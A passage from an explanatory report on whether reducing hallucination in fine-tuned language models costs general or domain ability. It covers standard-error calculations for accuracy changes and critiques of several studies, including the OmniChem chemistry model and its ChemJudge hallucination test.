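Model A gives more wrong answers than the base model and has less ability, so it is the product of a bad run. Model B's wrong answers fell from 400 to 120 while its arithmetic score fell by 6 points, which would look like evidence of a trade-off without model C. Model C gives equally few wrong answers and has almost the same arithmetic score as the base model, so B's loss was avoidable.

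The choice between C and D is harder. C gives 100 fewer wrong answers about drugs than D but also 65 fewer right ones, and its long answers contain fewer true claims. Their forced-answer scores are almost equal, so C seems able to answer about as many questions correctly as D but declines more of them. None of the four models combines C's low number of errors with D's high number of right answers. The hospital should choose C if avoiding a wrong answer about drugs is worth more than about two thirds of a right one, which it surely is in a hospital.

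The result shows that, with the methods tried, the loss is in answers about drugs, with no clear loss in arithmetic. It would still not prove that the frontier falls between C and D. When forced to answer, the model gets more than 500 questions right, so a method that made it better at judging when to answer might combine the strengths of both.

### How much of a change is noise

Model C's score on the other medical questions fell by one point, from 600 right answers to 590. To judge whether such a fall means anything, the hospital needs its standard error, the typical size of a change that comes only from the choice of test questions. For N questions, this is

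standard error = √( lost + gained − (gained − lost)²/N ) / N

If 80 of a model's answers on a 1,000-question test change from right to wrong and 80 change from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √160/1,000, or about 1.3 points. The 95% margin is about plus or minus 2.5 points. With that much noise, a model whose true accuracy hadn't changed would appear to fall by a point or more about one time in five. Reducing the margin to one point would take over 6,000 questions.

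Keeping the result for each question already helps. If the hospital had only two overall scores of around 70% and treated them as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 points.

A small change is also weak evidence that nothing was lost. Model C's arithmetic score fell by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.9. If the hospital had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of at most 2 points, this test would be too small to show that C met the requirement. Model B's 6-point loss is far too large to be noise of this kind.

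Retraining the model with the data in a different random order shows how much results vary between runs. Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. Claims from the same long answer often share an error, so the hospital should treat each whole answer, rather than each claim, as independent when calculating the margin of error for claim counts.

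### How the main studies compare with this design

Chen, Asai and colleagues, who developed the all-or-nothing reward, did much of what the design requires. They compared each model with its own starting point, tested it with and without abstention, counted true claims and tried different strengths of KL penalty. They also used different models to compute the reward and to check the final answers.

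The weak point is the stopping rule. Training ended if the score on any of ten ability tests, including the forced-answer tests, fell by more than 10%, so these tests are not independent evidence that the method preserves ability. The reported falls are mostly much smaller than the rule allowed, so the results are still encouraging, but tests that weren't used to decide when to stop would be better evidence.

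It is also unclear how the rule applied to rival methods. The model trained with the VeriScore reward lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, well beyond the limit. Either the rule did not apply to that model or the team reported a version that had already exceeded the limit. If the rule applied only to the new method, the comparison favours that method.

*Baichuan-M3* compares versions of a specialised model with and without the truth penalty, so it is a good test of the penalty's effect within medicine. But its ability benchmark, HealthBench, is entirely medical, and the team report no scores that show how much general ability the final model kept. They ran GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (coding) only to measure how fast the model generates text. The final hallucination test also uses a more careful version of the verifier from training. If that verifier tends to accept a certain kind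 of false claim, training could encourage such claims and the test could miss them.

Most studies of forgetting measure ability carefully but don't count false statements. Harmon and colleagues, for example, track individual items but use only multiple-choice questions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested both medical and general ability in their six medical models, but their main measures don't include a hallucination rate.

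A count of false claims would have been particularly useful there because the fine-tuned models wrote longer answers. HealthBench scores rose for all six models. In four of them, the completeness score rose by 19 to 32 points, while the accuracy score rose by only about 4 to 7. Adjusting for answer length cut the total gain of the largest model, Apertus-70B, from 9.9 points to 4.6. The models may have stated more true facts, more false ones or both. Judge models might not have been able to show which, since they found only one of four hallucinations in a check of the training data.

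Becker and colleagues' study comes closest to the full design, although it tests general-purpose models. It reports claim counts, refusals and general ability. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the share of known facts in the training answers while keeping the number of examples and refusals the same. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

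| Known facts, as a share of the facts kept | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,458 | about 1,190 | 22 |
| 50% | 5,806 | about 1,570 | 45 |
| 100% | 5,418 | about 980 | 97 |

Training only on known facts gave more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than training only on unknown facts, so it was better on both counts. From 50% to 100%, the model made about 390 fewer supported claims and 590 fewer unsupported ones, which again looks like a trade-off. However, the answers in the three training sets differed in length, which may explain part of the pattern. Becker and colleagues also say their findings still need testing in specialised fields, among other areas.

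### A chemistry model tested for both effects

*Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (Liu, Bie and colleagues, 2026) reports both hallucination and ability for OmniChem, a specialised chemistry model with 7 billion weights. Its developers used several cooperating language models to clean the training text, write examples and adjust the training.

The developers first continued pretraining on about 500,000 chemistry papers and 1,000 books. To limit forgetting, they mixed in general web text and Wikipedia, which made up 20% of the data at first and 40% later. They then fine-tuned the model on about 363,000 examples of worked reasoning and 200,000 question-answer pairs. One model playing a teacher and another playing a student wrote each pair, and a third checked it against the source paper.

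The last component, adaptive training, ran alongside these stages. A judge model scored saved versions for accuracy, hallucination and structure, and a controlling model used the scores to change the learning rate or the data.

The hallucination test, ChemJudge, has 471 open-ended questions about chemistry. Each answer starts with 10 points and loses one for every hallucination, or all 10 if the judge considers it irrelevant. The hallucination rate appears to be the share of all available points lost. Chemists with doctoral-level training reviewed the judge's decisions without knowing which model had written each answer, and overruled the judge when they disagreed.

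The team also tested accuracy on ThChem 1.0, their own set of 253 multiple-choice questions, and on ChemBench, an outside benchmark. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of the three components. In versions without the synthetic examples, they used ordinary chemistry questions instead. The table shows four of the eight versions.

| Version | ChemJudge hallucination rate (%) | ThChem 1.0 (%) | ChemBench (%) |
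|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.68 | 33.82 | 46.47 |
| Synthetic examples only | 19.26 | 11.29 | 39.08 |
| Pretraining and synthetic examples | 24.31 | 2.56 | no usable answers |
| All three components | 4.71 | 79.45 | 49.82 |

A developer could mistake the results of the two incomplete versions for a trade-off. Training on synthetic examples alone lowered hallucination slightly and the ChemBench score by 7 points. The complete training improved both, so reducing hallucination did not require a loss of chemical ability. Pretraining plus synthetic examples raised hallucination and cut accuracy to 2.56%, so both problems came from one bad training recipe. That score is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required format.

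Five of the six versions with incomplete training hallucinated more than the base model. With complete training, the hallucination rate fell by 78.3% according to these figures, although the abstract gives 79.46%. Within chemistry, this result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a specialised model must give up accuracy to hallucinate less.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Irrelevant answers lose all their points, so failing to address the question counts as hallucination. If one in ten of the base model's answers had been irrelevant, they would account for 10 of its 21.68 points. Liu, Bie and colleagues call the base model "unaligned", so it may well have had this problem. They also don't report the number of true claims, and a short answer with little content could lose few points.

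ChemJudge also guided the adaptive training. The team used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge during training and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the final test, which reduces the risk that OmniChem learned one judge's preferences. But training and the final test appear to use the same questions, so the result may not carry over fully to new ones. OmniChem gained only 3.35 points on ChemBench, which is a more independent test.

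All the published tests of OmniChem itself concern chemistry. The developers added general text to protect its other knowledge, but report no scores in history, coding or everyday instruction-following to show whether this worked.
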